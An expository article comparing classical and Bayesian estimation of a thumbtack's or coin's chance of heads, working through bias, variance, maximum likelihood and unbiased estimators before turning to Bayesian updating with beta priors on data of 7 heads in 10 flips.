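# Bayesian and Classical Estimation of a Coin's or Thumbtack's Unknown Chance of Heads

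## The thumbtack problem

A coin or a thumbtack has some chance of landing heads, and nobody can read that chance off the object with a ruler. Statisticians estimate it instead. They flip the object a number of times, count the heads, and use the counts to work out what the chance might be and how strongly to expect heads on the next flip. Two schools of statistics do this in different ways. Classical statisticians, whom many people call frequentists, pick a rule for turning flips into an estimate and judge the rule by how well it would do over many repetitions of the experiment. Bayesian statisticians, who take their name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, express their uncertainty about the chance as a probability distribution, revise that distribution when the flips come in, and average over it to predict. (Philosophers use "classical" differently. Readers of the Stanford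 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) will find it there as the name for Laplace's definition of probability, the share of equally possible cases in which an event happens.)

*A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (1996), by the computer scientist David Heckerman, describes throwing an ordinary thumbtack with a round, flat head in the air. The tack comes to rest either on its point, which counts as heads, or on its head with the point up, which counts as tails. It is flipped n + 1 times, and both the tack and the conditions of flipping remain stable. The problem is to find the probability of heads on the last flip, given the results of the first n. Heckerman's journal article *Bayesian Networks for Data Mining* (1997) repeats the passage almost word for word.

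Suppose the tack lands heads 7 times and tails 3 times in n = 10 tosses. Let h be the number of heads, t the number of tails, and θ (theta) the unknown chance of heads.

Nearly everyone has an estimate of a coin's chance of heads before the first flip. A coin of negligible thickness can land on either of two equivalent faces, so by symmetry the two probabilities must be equal, an argument that Mahadevan and Yong describe in an article on the physics of the toss. Experiment supports it. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, collected 350,757 flips from 48 people and 44 kinds of coin, and counted 175,421 heads, a proportion of 0.5001. Somebody who gets 7 heads in 10 flips of a coin can therefore reasonably go on believing that its chance of heads is about one half. A thumbtack has a disc at one end and a pin at the other, and no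 symmetry exchanges its two resting positions. One person might guess 0.4 and another 0.7, and neither would have a strong argument for the guess, so the estimate has to depend more on the flips.

Real thumbtack data may not follow Heckerman's convention for heads. *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (2024) quotes the protocol of a tack-rolling experiment by Beckett and Diaconis, who recorded a one when the tack landed point up, which is Heckerman's tails. They also started every tack point down. The starting position matters because θ depends on both the object and how it is thrown. Bartoš and colleagues tested a physical model on which a flipped coin tends to land on the side it started from, and their coins did so 50.8 per cent of the time. The rate varied between people, from about 60 per cent for one participant (1,682 of 2,800 flips) to slightly below half for several others,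 and the tendency weakened as people flipped more. If the 60 per cent participant's rate held, a coin they always started heads up would have a chance of heads of about 0.6, compared with about 0.4 if they always started it tails up. So "stable conditions" has to cover the starting position and the thrower as well as the tack.

### Two things called probability

The number θ is a physical probability, or chance. It is a fact about the tack and the throw, and does not depend on what anyone thinks about it. Another example is the chance that a radium atom decays within 10,000 years. A degree of belief measures how strongly a person expects an event, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone in Canberra who thinks it will probably rain this week, but is not sure, has a degree of belief in rain between one half and 1. Someone with a different forecast may have a different degree of belief, and neither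 person need be mistaken.

Chance and degree of belief are easy to confuse because "the probability of heads is one half" can describe either the tack or the speaker. They differ in the case of a thumbtack from a magic shop, which Heckerman mentions for another purpose. Suppose the shop sells tacks weighted heavily towards heads and tacks weighted heavily towards tails, and the buyer has no idea which kind is in the packet. The buyer's degree of belief in heads on the first flip should be 0.5, even though the buyer is confident that the chance of heads is nowhere near 0.5. If the first flip lands heads, the buyer's degree of belief in heads on the second rises sharply, but the chance does not change.

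A person can also hold a degree of belief about something that will only ever happen once. Heckerman's example, written in the 1990s, was whether the Chicago Bulls would win the 2001 championship. Someone who defines probability as a frequency over repeated trials can't give one here, because that season had no repetitions. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, held that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to a single person. A Bayesian can give a number in both cases, because the number describes somebody's confidence. Heckerman adds a case closer to the tack, a sugar cube tossed repeatedly onto a wet surface. The cube changes shape a little with every toss, so no two tosses share the same conditions and a long-run frequency is hard to define, but a Bayesian only needs to consider the next toss.

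One objection to this freedom is that it makes the numbers arbitrary and gives no reason why a feeling of confidence should obey the rules of probability. One reply uses betting. Take a person's degree of belief in an event to be the price at which he or she would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 dollar if the event happens. Someone whose degree of belief is 0.6 that the tack will land heads and also 0.6 that it will land tails would pay 60 cents for each bet, or 1.20 dollars in all, and collect exactly 1 dollar however the tack lands. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and a theorem that goes back to Frank Ramsey shows that anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability is vulnerable to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several weaknesses in the argument, including that people may refuse to bet or may buy at one price and sell at another.

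Another reply does not involve money. Heckerman (2023), in *Heckerthoughts*, a retrospective on a career in artificial intelligence, starts from three requirements. A single number should express how strongly a person believes a proposition. The belief in "x and y" should depend continuously on, and increase with, the belief in x given y and the belief in y. The belief in "not x" should depend only on the belief in x. From these requirements the physicist Richard Cox, and later the mathematician János Aczél under weaker assumptions, derived the ordinary rules of probability. The probability of "x and y" is the probability of x given y times the probability of y, and the probability of "not x" is 1 minus the probability of x. Other writers reached the same rules from different requirements, which Heckerman regards as a particularly strong reason to use the rules for beliefs. It is a good reason,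 but it determines only how a person's numbers must fit together, not which numbers to start with.

### The probability wheel

Decision analysts use a wheel to put a number on a belief. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, reprint a practical guide by Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, whose version is a disc with a blue sector, a red sector of adjustable size and a fixed pointer. For the thumbtack, the interviewer would let the subject try to win a prize by betting either that the tack lands heads or that the spinning disc stops with the pointer in the red. If the subject prefers the tack, the interviewer enlarges the red sector; if the subject prefers the disc, the interviewer shrinks it. If the subject chooses the tack when half the disc is red, chooses the disc when 70 per cent is red, and has no preference at 60 per cent, the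 subject's degree of belief in heads is 0.6.

The method requires the subject to judge that the disc is equally likely to stop at any position, which most people do easily. It follows that the probability of red equals red's share of the area. Because both bets carry the same prize, the interviewer need not know how much the subject values money. That would matter if the interviewer inferred beliefs from betting prices, since a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one. The method still fails when the event itself would change what the prize is worth. For example, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended, when the money would have been worthless to him. This problem does not arise with a thumbtack, because the way it lands does not change the value of the prize.

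Spetzler and Staël von Holstein found the wheel useful only for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, because people cannot tell very thin sectors apart. For rarer events, an interviewer can use a different comparison, such as ten heads in a row from a fair coin, which has a probability of roughly 1 in 1,000. Even in the middle of the range, people cannot distinguish a belief of 0.601 from one of 0.599, but Heckerman argues that few decisions depend on the difference. The subject's judgment is a more serious source of error. People rely too heavily on whatever they heard most recently, and they tend to adjust too little from a figure they already have in mind.

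### What both schools accept

We assume that the chance θ of heads is the same on all ten flips and that the flips are independent given θ. Someone who knows θ therefore learns nothing about later flips from earlier ones. But for someone who does not know θ, early heads are a reason to expect more heads, as with the magic-shop tack.

Suppose the ten flips came out in the order H H T H H H T H T H. Each head has probability θ and each tail has probability 1 - θ, and independence allows us to multiply them. Collecting the seven factors of θ and the three factors of 1 - θ gives θ^7(1-θ)^3. For any sequence with h heads and t tails the same steps give

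θ^h(1-θ)^t.

Statisticians call this expression the likelihood when they hold the flips fixed and let θ vary. For the running data it takes these values:

| Chance of heads, θ | Probability of the observed sequence |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.000075 |
| 0.5 | 0.000977 |
| 0.7 | 0.002224 |
| 0.9 | 0.000478 |

Every entry is small because any particular sequence of ten flips is improbable. The comparisons between entries matter. A chance of 0.7 makes the observed flips about 2.3 times as probable as a chance of 0.5 does, and about 30 times as probable as a chance of 0.3. The table does not give the probability that θ is 0.7, because the likelihood is not a probability distribution over θ. The area under its curve between 0 and 1 is 1/1320 here, and a distribution would need an area of 1.

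Once the numbers of heads, h, and tails, t, are known, the order of the flips gives no further information about θ. For example, ten flips can contain seven heads in 120 different orders, each with probability θ^7(1-θ)^3, so the total probability of seven heads is 120θ^7(1-θ)^3. Given that there were seven heads, each order therefore has probability 1/120, whatever the value of θ. Statisticians call h and t sufficient statistics for θ.

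The result assumes a single constant θ, and the order of the flips can still be evidence about whether that assumption holds. Seven heads followed by three tails has the same likelihood as the mixed sequence above, but an experimenter who saw it might wonder whether the pin had bent after the seventh flip. Heckerman notes that if θ is constant, Bayesians and classical statisticians agree on the likelihood.

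### Two recipes

Heckerman took the thumbtack from a paper by Ronald Howard, the Stanford decision analyst who later supervised Heckerman's doctorate. *Decision analysis* (Howard, 1970) compared the two schools mainly with a coin, a 1964 American quarter that landed heads 54 times in 100 tosses. When Howard asked groups of people to estimate its probability of heads, most said 0.50, a minority said 0.54, and a few said something like 0.51.

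Howard traced the first answer to hypothesis testing. A tester assumes that the coin is fair unless the result would be rare for a fair coin, and by the usual 5 per cent standard, 40 to 60 heads in 100 tosses is not rare enough. At 61 heads, the tester rejects fairness but has no other value to replace it. A thumbtack is a harder case because there is no obvious hypothesis to start with. Those who said 0.54 had picked the value of θ that makes the observed tosses most probable. Howard preferred a Bayesian answer. After 54 heads in 100 tosses, someone who started out two-thirds sure that the long-run proportion of heads lies between 0.45 and 0.55 should assign a probability of 0.52 to heads on the next toss.

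Howard also saw that one turn of the probability wheel is not enough, because it gives a person's degree of belief about the next flip but doesn't show how to update that belief after the flip. Updating it requires a probability distribution over the possible values of θ.

In Heckerman's simplified account, the classical and Bayesian approaches both assume that the tack has a definite but unknown chance of heads, θ. The classical statistician estimates θ from the first n flips, using a rule with low bias and low variance (roughly, one whose estimates average close to the true value and vary little from one experiment to the next), and uses the estimate as the probability of heads on flip n + 1. The Bayesian puts a probability distribution on θ, updates it on the same flips by Bayes' rule, and uses the average value of θ under the updated distribution as the probability of heads on flip n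 + 1.

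## Classical estimation

A classical statistician starts by choosing an estimator, a rule that turns any set of flips into a guess at θ. One estimator divides the number of heads by the number of flips. Another gives 1 if the first flip lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and a third gives 0.5 whatever happens. The number that a rule gives for a particular set of flips is an estimate. For 7 heads in 10 flips, the first rule gives the estimate 0.7. Fisher (1922) set out much of the classical theory in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*. He complained there that statisticians used the same names for the true value and for the figure they calculated from data, and he blamed this confusion for holding the subject back.

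Nobody can check how close 0.7 is to θ, because θ is unknown. But we can pick a value for θ, list every data set that ten flips could produce, work out how probable each one is, and see how the rule's estimates are spread around the value we picked. Then we do the same for other values of θ. Heckerman describes the classical procedure this way and reports a Bayesian objection to it, which is that there is only one data set, and anyone who had a second would pool it with the first. A classical statistician can agree and still want the calculation, because it tests the rule on known values of θ, as an engineer tests a thermometer on known temperatures.

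### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Two flips are few enough to write out in full. The table takes θ to be 0.7 and compares the three rules above.

| Flips | Probability | When θ = 0.7 | Heads ÷ flips | First flip only | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H H | θ^2 | 0.49 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| H T | θ(1-θ) | 0.21 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| T H | θ(1-θ) | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| T T | (1-θ)^2 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

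The average of an estimator weights each estimate by its probability. For heads divided by flips, the average is 0.49 × 1 + 0.21 × 0.5 + 0.21 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0 = 0.7, which equals θ. Bias is this average minus θ, so the rule has a bias of 0 here. Statisticians call a rule unbiased if its bias is 0 for every θ. The first-flip rule also averages 0.7. Always answering 0.5 has a bias of -0.2.

Variance is the average squared distance between the estimates and their own average. It comes to 0.105 for heads divided by flips, 0.21 for the first-flip rule, and 0 for the constant rule, whose estimates never move. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimates and θ itself, and it combines the other two quantities. Write T for the estimate and m for its average. Then

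T - θ = (T - m) + (m - θ).

Squaring the right-hand side gives (T - m)^2 + 2(T - m)(m - θ) + (m - θ)^2. Now average over all the data sets. The first term becomes the variance. The last is the bias squared, which is the same for every data set. The middle term vanishes, because m - θ is a constant and T - m averages 0. So

mean squared error = variance + bias^2.

When θ = 0.7, the constant rule that always estimates 0.5 has a mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) of 0 + 0.2^2 = 0.04. This is less than half the error of heads divided by flips, which is 0.105 with two flips. The constant rule does better, even though it ignores the data, because 0.5 is fairly near 0.7. With two flips it does better whenever θ lies between about 0.21 and 0.79, and with ten flips the range shrinks to between about 0.35 and 0.65.

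A different measure of error would not remove this difficulty. The rule "always 0.5" has no error when θ is 0.5, so a rule that was best for every θ would have to answer 0.5 every time. By the same reasoning, it would also have to answer 0.7 every time, which is impossible. In *A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem*, Vos (2026) interprets several familiar parts of the theory as ways to deal with this difficulty. A statistician can accept a rule that no other rule beats everywhere, judge each rule by its error at the θ where it does worst (the minimax approach), average the error over θ with chosen weights, or consider only unbiased rules, which excludes every constant rule.

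### Maximum likelihood

Heads divided by flips, or h/n, is also what comes out of a quite different idea, which is to choose the θ that makes the observed flips most probable. The likelihood is θ^h(1-θ)^t. Its logarithm is largest at the same θ and is easier to handle:

h log θ + t log(1-θ).

The slope of this curve is h/θ - t/(1-θ). As θ rises, h/θ falls and t/(1-θ) grows, so the slope goes from positive to negative and crosses zero once, at the peak. Setting the slope to zero gives h(1-θ) = tθ, so h = (h + t)θ = nθ and θ = h/n. With 7 heads and 3 tails, the slope is zero at θ = 0.7, where 7/0.7 and 3/0.3 both equal 10. If every flip lands heads, the likelihood is θ^n, which peaks at θ = 1, and if every flip lands tails, it peaks at θ = 0. Satsangi (2026), in *Greedy Resource Allocation for Online Estimation of Independent Bernoulli Processes*, points out that the formula h/n covers these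 cases too.

Stigler (2007), in *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood*, traces this result to Joseph Louis Lagrange, who showed in 1769 that a set of observations is most probable when the chances equal the observed relative frequencies. But Stigler finds no reasoned defence of the method in that period, beyond its making the only available probability as large as possible. This is a weak argument because the θ that makes the data most probable need not be close to the true one. When the young Ronald Fisher sent Karl Pearson a note on the subject in 1916, Pearson rejected it partly for want of a convincing rationale. Fisher supplied one in 1922, arguing that in large samples the estimate would have the smallest scatter about the true value. The classical case for maximum likelihood therefore rests on how the estimates behave over repeated samples.

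For the tack that behaviour is easy to work out. Score each flip 1 for heads and 0 for tails. One flip averages θ, and its variance is θ(1-θ)^2 + (1-θ)θ^2, which simplifies to θ(1-θ). The number of heads is the sum of n such scores. Its average is nθ, and because the flips are independent the variances add up to nθ(1-θ). Dividing the sum by n divides its average by n and its variance by n^2. So h/n has average θ, whatever θ is, and variance θ(1-θ)/n. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of the error:

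| True chance θ | Variance, n = 10 | Standard deviation, n = 10 | Variance, n = 1,000 | Standard deviation, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.158 | 0.00025 | 0.0158 |
| 0.7 | 0.021 | 0.145 | 0.00021 | 0.0145 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.095 | 0.00009 | 0.0095 |

Making a hundred times as many flips cuts the typical error to a tenth. The error is largest for a fair coin and shrinks as the chance of heads approaches 0 or 1, so chances near one half are the hardest to estimate, as Satsangi notes.

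The number of heads in ten flips varies a lot from one experiment to another. If θ is 0.7, exactly 7 heads come up in about 27 per cent of experiments, and 6, 7 or 8 heads in about 70 per cent. In 15 per cent of experiments, the tack lands heads on half the flips or fewer.

### The only unbiased rule

Could some cleverer rule also be unbiased and scatter less? Take first the rules that use only the count of heads. The lecture notes for Simon Fraser University's *STAT 801*, a course in mathematical statistics, show that h/n is the only unbiased one. Suppose g(k) is the estimate that some other unbiased rule gives after k heads, and let d(k) = g(k) - k/n be the difference between the two rules. Both average θ, so the difference averages 0:

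the sum over k from 0 to n of d(k) C(n,k) θ^k(1-θ)^(n-k) = 0 for every θ,

where C(n,k) is the number of orders in which k heads can fall among n flips. The left side is a polynomial in θ. A polynomial that equals 0 for every θ between 0 and 1 must have every coefficient equal to 0.

We can then go through the coefficients one at a time. Every term except k = 0 contains a factor of θ, so the constant term of the polynomial is d(0), and d(0) = 0. Then only k = 1 contributes to the coefficient of θ, which is n × d(1), so d(1) = 0. The coefficient of θ^2 now comes only from k = 2, so d(2) = 0, and so on up to k = n. The other rule is therefore h/n. The argument needs the average to be right for every θ, because if we cared only about θ = 0.7, the rule "always estimate 0.7" would also be unbiased.

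Rules that look at the order of the flips give more freedom. The first-flip rule is unbiased, and so is one that gives the first flip nine times the weight of the second. But take any such rule T and average its estimates over all the orders that contain k heads. Those orders are equally probable whatever θ is, so this averaging does not change the rule's overall average. It produces an unbiased rule that uses only the count, which has to be k/n. T therefore scatters around h/n, and its variance is

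variance of T = variance of h/n + average of (T - h/n)^2.

In the two-flip table, the first-flip rule has a variance of 0.21. Half of that, 0.105, is the variance of h/2, and the other half comes from using the order of the flips. Any unbiased rule that sometimes differs from h/n has a larger variance than h/n. Halmos (1946), in *The Theory of Unbiased Estimation*, proved a similar result that applies well beyond coins. Under broad conditions, only one unbiased estimate ignores the order of the observations, and it has the least variance of all unbiased estimates. For the tack, h/n is both the maximum-likelihood estimate and the unbiased estimate with the least variance. Nguyen, Pal and Dang (2026), in *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method*, use it as the standard for judging their own estimators.

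### Where unbiasedness goes wrong

When a tack with chance θ of landing heads is flipped once, let g(1) be the estimate of θ after heads and g(0) the estimate after tails. An unbiased rule must satisfy g(1)θ + g(0)(1-θ) = θ for every θ, so g(1) = 1 and g(0) = 0. After a single head, the unbiased estimate is therefore that the tack never lands tails. An add-constant rule avoids this by adding a few imaginary heads and tails to the counts, but it is biased.

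Unbiasedness also causes trouble when we estimate a function of θ. The chance that two flips both land heads is θ^2, and the natural estimate is (h/n)^2, or 0.49 after 7 heads in 10. But the average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance, so (h/n)^2 averages θ^2 + θ(1-θ)/n. If θ is 0.7 and n is 10, that is 0.511 rather than 0.49. Vos, following lectures by the statistician R. R. Bahadur, gives the unbiased replacement, h(h-1)/(n(n-1)). This is the share of ordered pairs of flips in which both landed heads, here 42 out of 90, or 0.467. A statistician who insists on unbiasedness therefore has to estimate θ as 0.7 but θ^2 as 0.467 rather than 0.49. After a single head in ten flips the formula gives 0, although a tack that has landed heads once must have some chance of doing so twice. Maximum likelihood avoids this inconsistency because its estimate of θ^2 is the square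 of its estimate of θ. Stigler reports that this property impressed Fisher so much in 1912 that he called the criterion "absolute".

An estimate can also fall outside the possible range. The variance of one flip, θ(1-θ), is never more than 1/4. Its best unbiased estimate is h(n-h)/(n(n-1)), which equals 1/2 after one head and one tail.

Some other quantities have no unbiased estimate. With n flips, the average of any estimator is a sum of terms in θ^k(1-θ)^(n-k), and so a polynomial in θ of degree at most n. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, give a short proof of the converse, that every such polynomial has an unbiased estimate. The odds of heads, θ/(1-θ), grow without limit as θ approaches 1, and no polynomial does that, so no fixed number of flips allows an unbiased estimate of the odds. (Unbiased estimates do exist under plans that let the number of flips vary, as *Estimating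 odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) shows.) The maximum-likelihood estimate of the odds is h/t, or 7/3 for the running data. It is infinite when all the flips land heads, which always has some probability, so its average is infinite too.

The same theorem applies to the distance between θ and 1/2, which measures how far a coin is from fair. This distance has a corner at 1/2, so it is not a polynomial. Berta and colleagues study how to measure the errors of probability forecasts, and they need this case because the distance is the error of a forecaster who always says 1/2. The obvious estimate is the distance between h/n and 1/2. For a fair coin flipped ten times, this estimate averages 0.12, although the true distance is 0.

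Hardy's *An Illuminating Counterexample* describes a worse case. Suppose calls reach a switchboard at random, at an unknown steady rate, and we count them for an hour to estimate the probability that no calls will come in the next two hours. The only unbiased rule gives an estimate of 1 if the count is even and -1 if it is odd. After 200 calls, we would have to estimate that two hours without calls are certain, and after 3 calls, that their probability is -1. Maximum likelihood, which is biased here, gives about 0.0025 after 3 calls.

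### The classical reply

Classical statisticians know these cases; most of the examples come from their own textbooks and lectures. The Simon Fraser notes, from a lecture on unbiased estimation, call the principle that a good estimate is unbiased "a load of hog wash". The classical approach requires a rule to perform well over repeated experiments, and being unbiased is one of several ways to do that. Fisher's criteria in 1922 were consistency (the rule gives the right answer when applied to the whole population), efficiency (in large samples it has the least possible standard deviation) and sufficiency (it uses all the relevant information in the sample). They did not include unbiasedness. A statistician who cares about mean squared error can accept a little bias in exchange for a larger cut in variance.

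Large samples also make the bias of reasonable rules unimportant. When θ = 0.7, the estimate (h/n)^2 of θ^2 has a bias of 0.021 and a standard deviation of about 0.20 at 10 flips. At 1,000 flips the bias is 0.00021 and the standard deviation about 0.020, so the bias is a hundredth of the standard deviation. The estimate h/t of the odds has an infinite average for every n, because every flip may land heads. But the probability of that is about 3 per cent in 10 flips and about 1 in 10^155 in 1,000, and Bahadur argued that with enough flips it can be ignored.

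Even with large samples, though, another estimator can do better than maximum likelihood for some values of θ. Stigler recounts a famous example that Joseph Hodges presented in 1951. Hodges used measurements with normally distributed errors, but a similar rule works for coins. It estimates θ as exactly 0.5 whenever h/n is within 1/n^(1/4) of 0.5, and as h/n otherwise. With 1,000 flips the margin is 0.18. If the coin is fair, this rule is almost always exactly right, while h/n is typically off by 0.016. But the rule can do much worse than h/n when the coin is only nearly fair. If θ is 0.6, it still gives 0.5 almost every time, an error more than six times the standard deviation of h/n.

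## Bayesian estimation

The classical calculations above averaged over all the data sets that a fixed θ could produce. Bayesian estimation instead takes the observed flips as given and averages over the possible values of θ, which requires a probability distribution over θ.

That distribution describes one person's uncertainty about θ, which Bayesian and classical statisticians both take to be a fixed number. Many textbooks instead say that classical statisticians treat θ as fixed and Bayesians treat it as random, and *Statistical significance and its critics* quotes a prominent Bayesian, Jay Kadane, in almost those words. Gezerlis and Williams (2022) count this claim among the six in *Six textbook mistakes in data analysis*, and quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes: "what is distributed is not the parameter, but the probability." The course notes *Interpretations of Statistics* illustrate the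 idea by asking students to sketch a distribution for their instructor's age at noon on a given day, which is a single number the students are unsure of.

Some classical statisticians reject giving θ a probability distribution. According to *Bayesian and Frequentist Estimation and Inference*, teaching notes adapted from work by the statistician Philip Stark, a frequentist regards the truth of a hypothesis as "not random, just unknown", so a probability for it generally makes no sense. *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?* (2011) likewise asks how anyone can reasonably attach probabilities to a constant that is merely hidden from view. The same paper accepts the Bayesian calculation when θ comes from a real source with a known distribution, such as a bag of coins whose contents we know. The disagreement is over a single tack with no such source, where the starting distribution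 can only express somebody's belief.

### Three possible coins

An exercise in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Class 13 in-class problems* (2022) uses a bag of coins with chances of heads of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, in the ratio 1 to 2 to 1. Someone draws a coin at random, so the probabilities of the three types before any flip, called the prior, are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

The running data began H H T. To update on the first head, multiply each prior probability by the probability of heads for that type of coin, add up the products, and divide each product by the total:

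| Chance of heads, θ | Prior | Probability of the flip | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.5 | 1 |

Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For the second flip, the last column becomes the prior, and the same steps apply. A tail calls for multiplying by 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 instead. Continuing in this way gives:

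| Flips seen | θ = 0.25 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| H | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| H H | 0.056 | 0.444 | 0.500 |
| H H T | 0.107 | 0.571 | 0.321 |
| All ten (7 heads, 3 tails) | 0.006 | 0.481 | 0.513 |

(The MIT exercise has two tails, so its answers are those in the H H row with θ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75 swapped.) After ten flips, the coin with θ = 0.25 has a posterior probability close to zero. The other two are almost equally probable, because the data are about twice as likely under θ = 0.75 as under θ = 0.5, but the bag held twice as many fair coins as coins with θ = 0.75.

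The list has no coin with θ = 0.7, so that value has a prior probability of zero, which stays zero after any number of flips. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture moves on to a longer list of five types, mixed in the ratio 1:2:3:2:1, whose chances of heads are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With that bag, 7 heads in 10 flips give 0.7 a posterior probability of 0.56 and 0.5 a probability of 0.37. But a tack's chance of heads could be any number between 0 and 1, so a continuous range has to replace the list.

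### Bayes' rule for any θ

When θ can take any value in a continuous range, probabilities are areas under a curve. The height of the curve at θ is the probability density, p(θ), and the total area is 1. The probability that θ lies in a narrow interval is roughly the curve's height there times the interval's width. The height is not a probability and can exceed 1. *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*, a chapter of the online textbook *Bayes Rules!*, advises using heights to compare the plausibility of two values of θ.

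Bayes' rule follows from the product rule of probability. The probability of "θ and the data" equals the probability of the data times that of θ given the data, and it also equals the probability of θ times that of the data given θ. Setting the two equal and dividing gives

p(θ | data) = p(θ) × θ^h(1-θ)^t / p(data).

The left side is the posterior density. The numerator multiplies the prior density by the likelihood, as in the table of three coins. The denominator corresponds to the total in that table, except that the sum has become an integral:

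p(data) = the integral from 0 to 1 of p(θ) θ^h(1-θ)^t dθ.

The integral in the denominator does not depend on θ, so it changes the scale of the posterior curve but not its shape. Recording only the number of heads, rather than the full sequence of tosses, multiplies the likelihood for the example data by 120, but this factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

### The beta distribution

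For most priors somebody has to compute that integral numerically. One family of priors makes it unnecessary. The beta distribution Beta(a, b), for positive a and b, has a density proportional to

θ^(a-1)(1-θ)^(b-1).

When a and b are whole numbers, *Conjugate priors* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022) gives the constant that makes the area under the Beta(a, b) density equal 1 as (a+b-1)!/((a-1)!(b-1)!). Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every value of θ is equally plausible. The curve is symmetric about one half when a and b are equal, favours values of θ above one half when a is larger, and narrows as both grow in proportion.

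Start with Beta(a, b) as the prior and observe h heads and t tails. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood:

θ^(a-1)(1-θ)^(b-1) × θ^h(1-θ)^t = θ^(a+h-1)(1-θ)^(b+t-1).

The right side has the form of a beta density with a + h in place of a and b + t in place of b. Only one constant can give a curve of that shape an area of 1, as Orloff and Bloom point out, so the posterior must be Beta(a+h, b+t). The update therefore adds the number of heads to a and the number of tails to b. Statisticians call a family of priors conjugate when the posterior always belongs to the same family.

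The mean of a beta distribution can be found the same way. It is the area under the curve of θ times the density. Multiplying by θ turns the shape of Beta(a, b) into that of Beta(a+1, b), so the area is the normalizing constant of Beta(a, b) divided by that of Beta(a+1, b), which simplifies to a/(a+b). The variance is ab/((a+b)^2(a+b+1)).

### Seven heads in ten

Take the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), and leave aside for now whether it is the right one. Seven heads and three tails turn it into Beta(8, 4), with density

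1320 θ^7(1-θ)^3.

The 1320 is the reciprocal of the area under the likelihood curve. The posterior mean is 8/12, or 0.667, a little below the classical estimate of 0.7. The posterior standard deviation is 0.131, compared with 0.289 for the flat prior. At θ = 0.7 the posterior density is 2.94, so the probability that θ lies between 0.695 and 0.705 is about 0.029.

How probable is it that the tack lands heads more often than tails? Multiplying out (1-θ)^3 and integrating gives the probability that θ is below any value x:

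165x^8 - 440x^9 + 396x^10 - 120x^11.

At x = 1 this equals 1, as it should. At x = 0.5 it equals 232/2048, or 0.113. Someone who began with the flat prior should therefore assign a probability of 0.887 to θ exceeding one half, up from 0.5 before the flips. A classical statistician cannot make such a statement, because on the classical view θ either exceeds one half or does not.

### One flip at a time

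A person who updates after every flip gets to the same place:

| Flip | Result | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.289 |
| 1 | H | Beta(2, 1) | 0.667 | 0.236 |
| 2 | H | Beta(3, 1) | 0.750 | 0.194 |
| 3 | T | Beta(3, 2) | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 4 | H | Beta(4, 2) | 0.667 | 0.178 |
| 5 | H | Beta(5, 2) | 0.714 | 0.160 |
| 6 | H | Beta(6, 2) | 0.750 | 0.144 |
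| 7 | T | Beta(6, 3) | 0.667 | 0.149 |
| 8 | H | Beta(7, 3) | 0.700 | 0.138 |
| 9 | T | Beta(7, 4) | 0.636 | 0.139 |
| 10 | H | Beta(8, 4) | 0.667 | 0.131 |

The order of the flips affects the intermediate distributions but not the final one, because each head adds 1 to the first number and each tail adds 1 to the second. Each of the three tails made the distribution slightly wider. A surprising flip can leave a person less sure than before, although on average a flip narrows the distribution.

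The result holds for any prior, because multiplying by the likelihoods one after another is the same as multiplying by all of them together. *Bayes Rules!* gives a proof in its chapter *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, but it mistakenly takes the probability of two observations together to be the product of their separate probabilities. That is right only for someone who knows θ. With the bag of three coins, each flip considered alone has a 0.5 probability of heads, and the product is 0.25, but the probability of two heads is 0.281. The second factor should be the probability of heads given that the first flip landed heads, which is 0.5625, and 0.5 × 0.5625 gives 0.281. The proof works with that correction.

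### A weighted average

After h heads in n flips, the posterior mean is (a+h)/(a+b+n), an add-constant rule. Splitting the fraction in two shows what it does:

(a+h)/(a+b+n) = [(a+b)/(a+b+n)] × a/(a+b) + [n/(a+b+n)] × h/n.

The first term contains the prior mean, a/(a+b), and the second contains the observed share of heads. The two weights add up to 1. For the running data, the prior has a weight of 2/12 and the flips have a weight of 10/12, so the posterior mean is (2/12) × 0.5 + (10/12) × 0.7 = 0.667. A Beta(10, 10) prior, which is also centred on one half but much narrower, would have a weight of 20/30 and give a posterior mean of 0.567. The sum a + b thus acts like a number of flips already seen.

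The prior has less weight in the posterior mean when there are more data. *Bayes Rules!* gives two imaginary analysts the same prior, Beta(14, 1), for the share of films that pass the Bechdel test, which requires two women in the film to talk to each other about something besides a man. One analyst finds that 6 of 13 films pass and the other that 46 of 99 do, both about 46 per cent. The prior's weight is 0.54 for the first analyst and 0.13 for the second, and their posterior means are 0.71 and 0.53.

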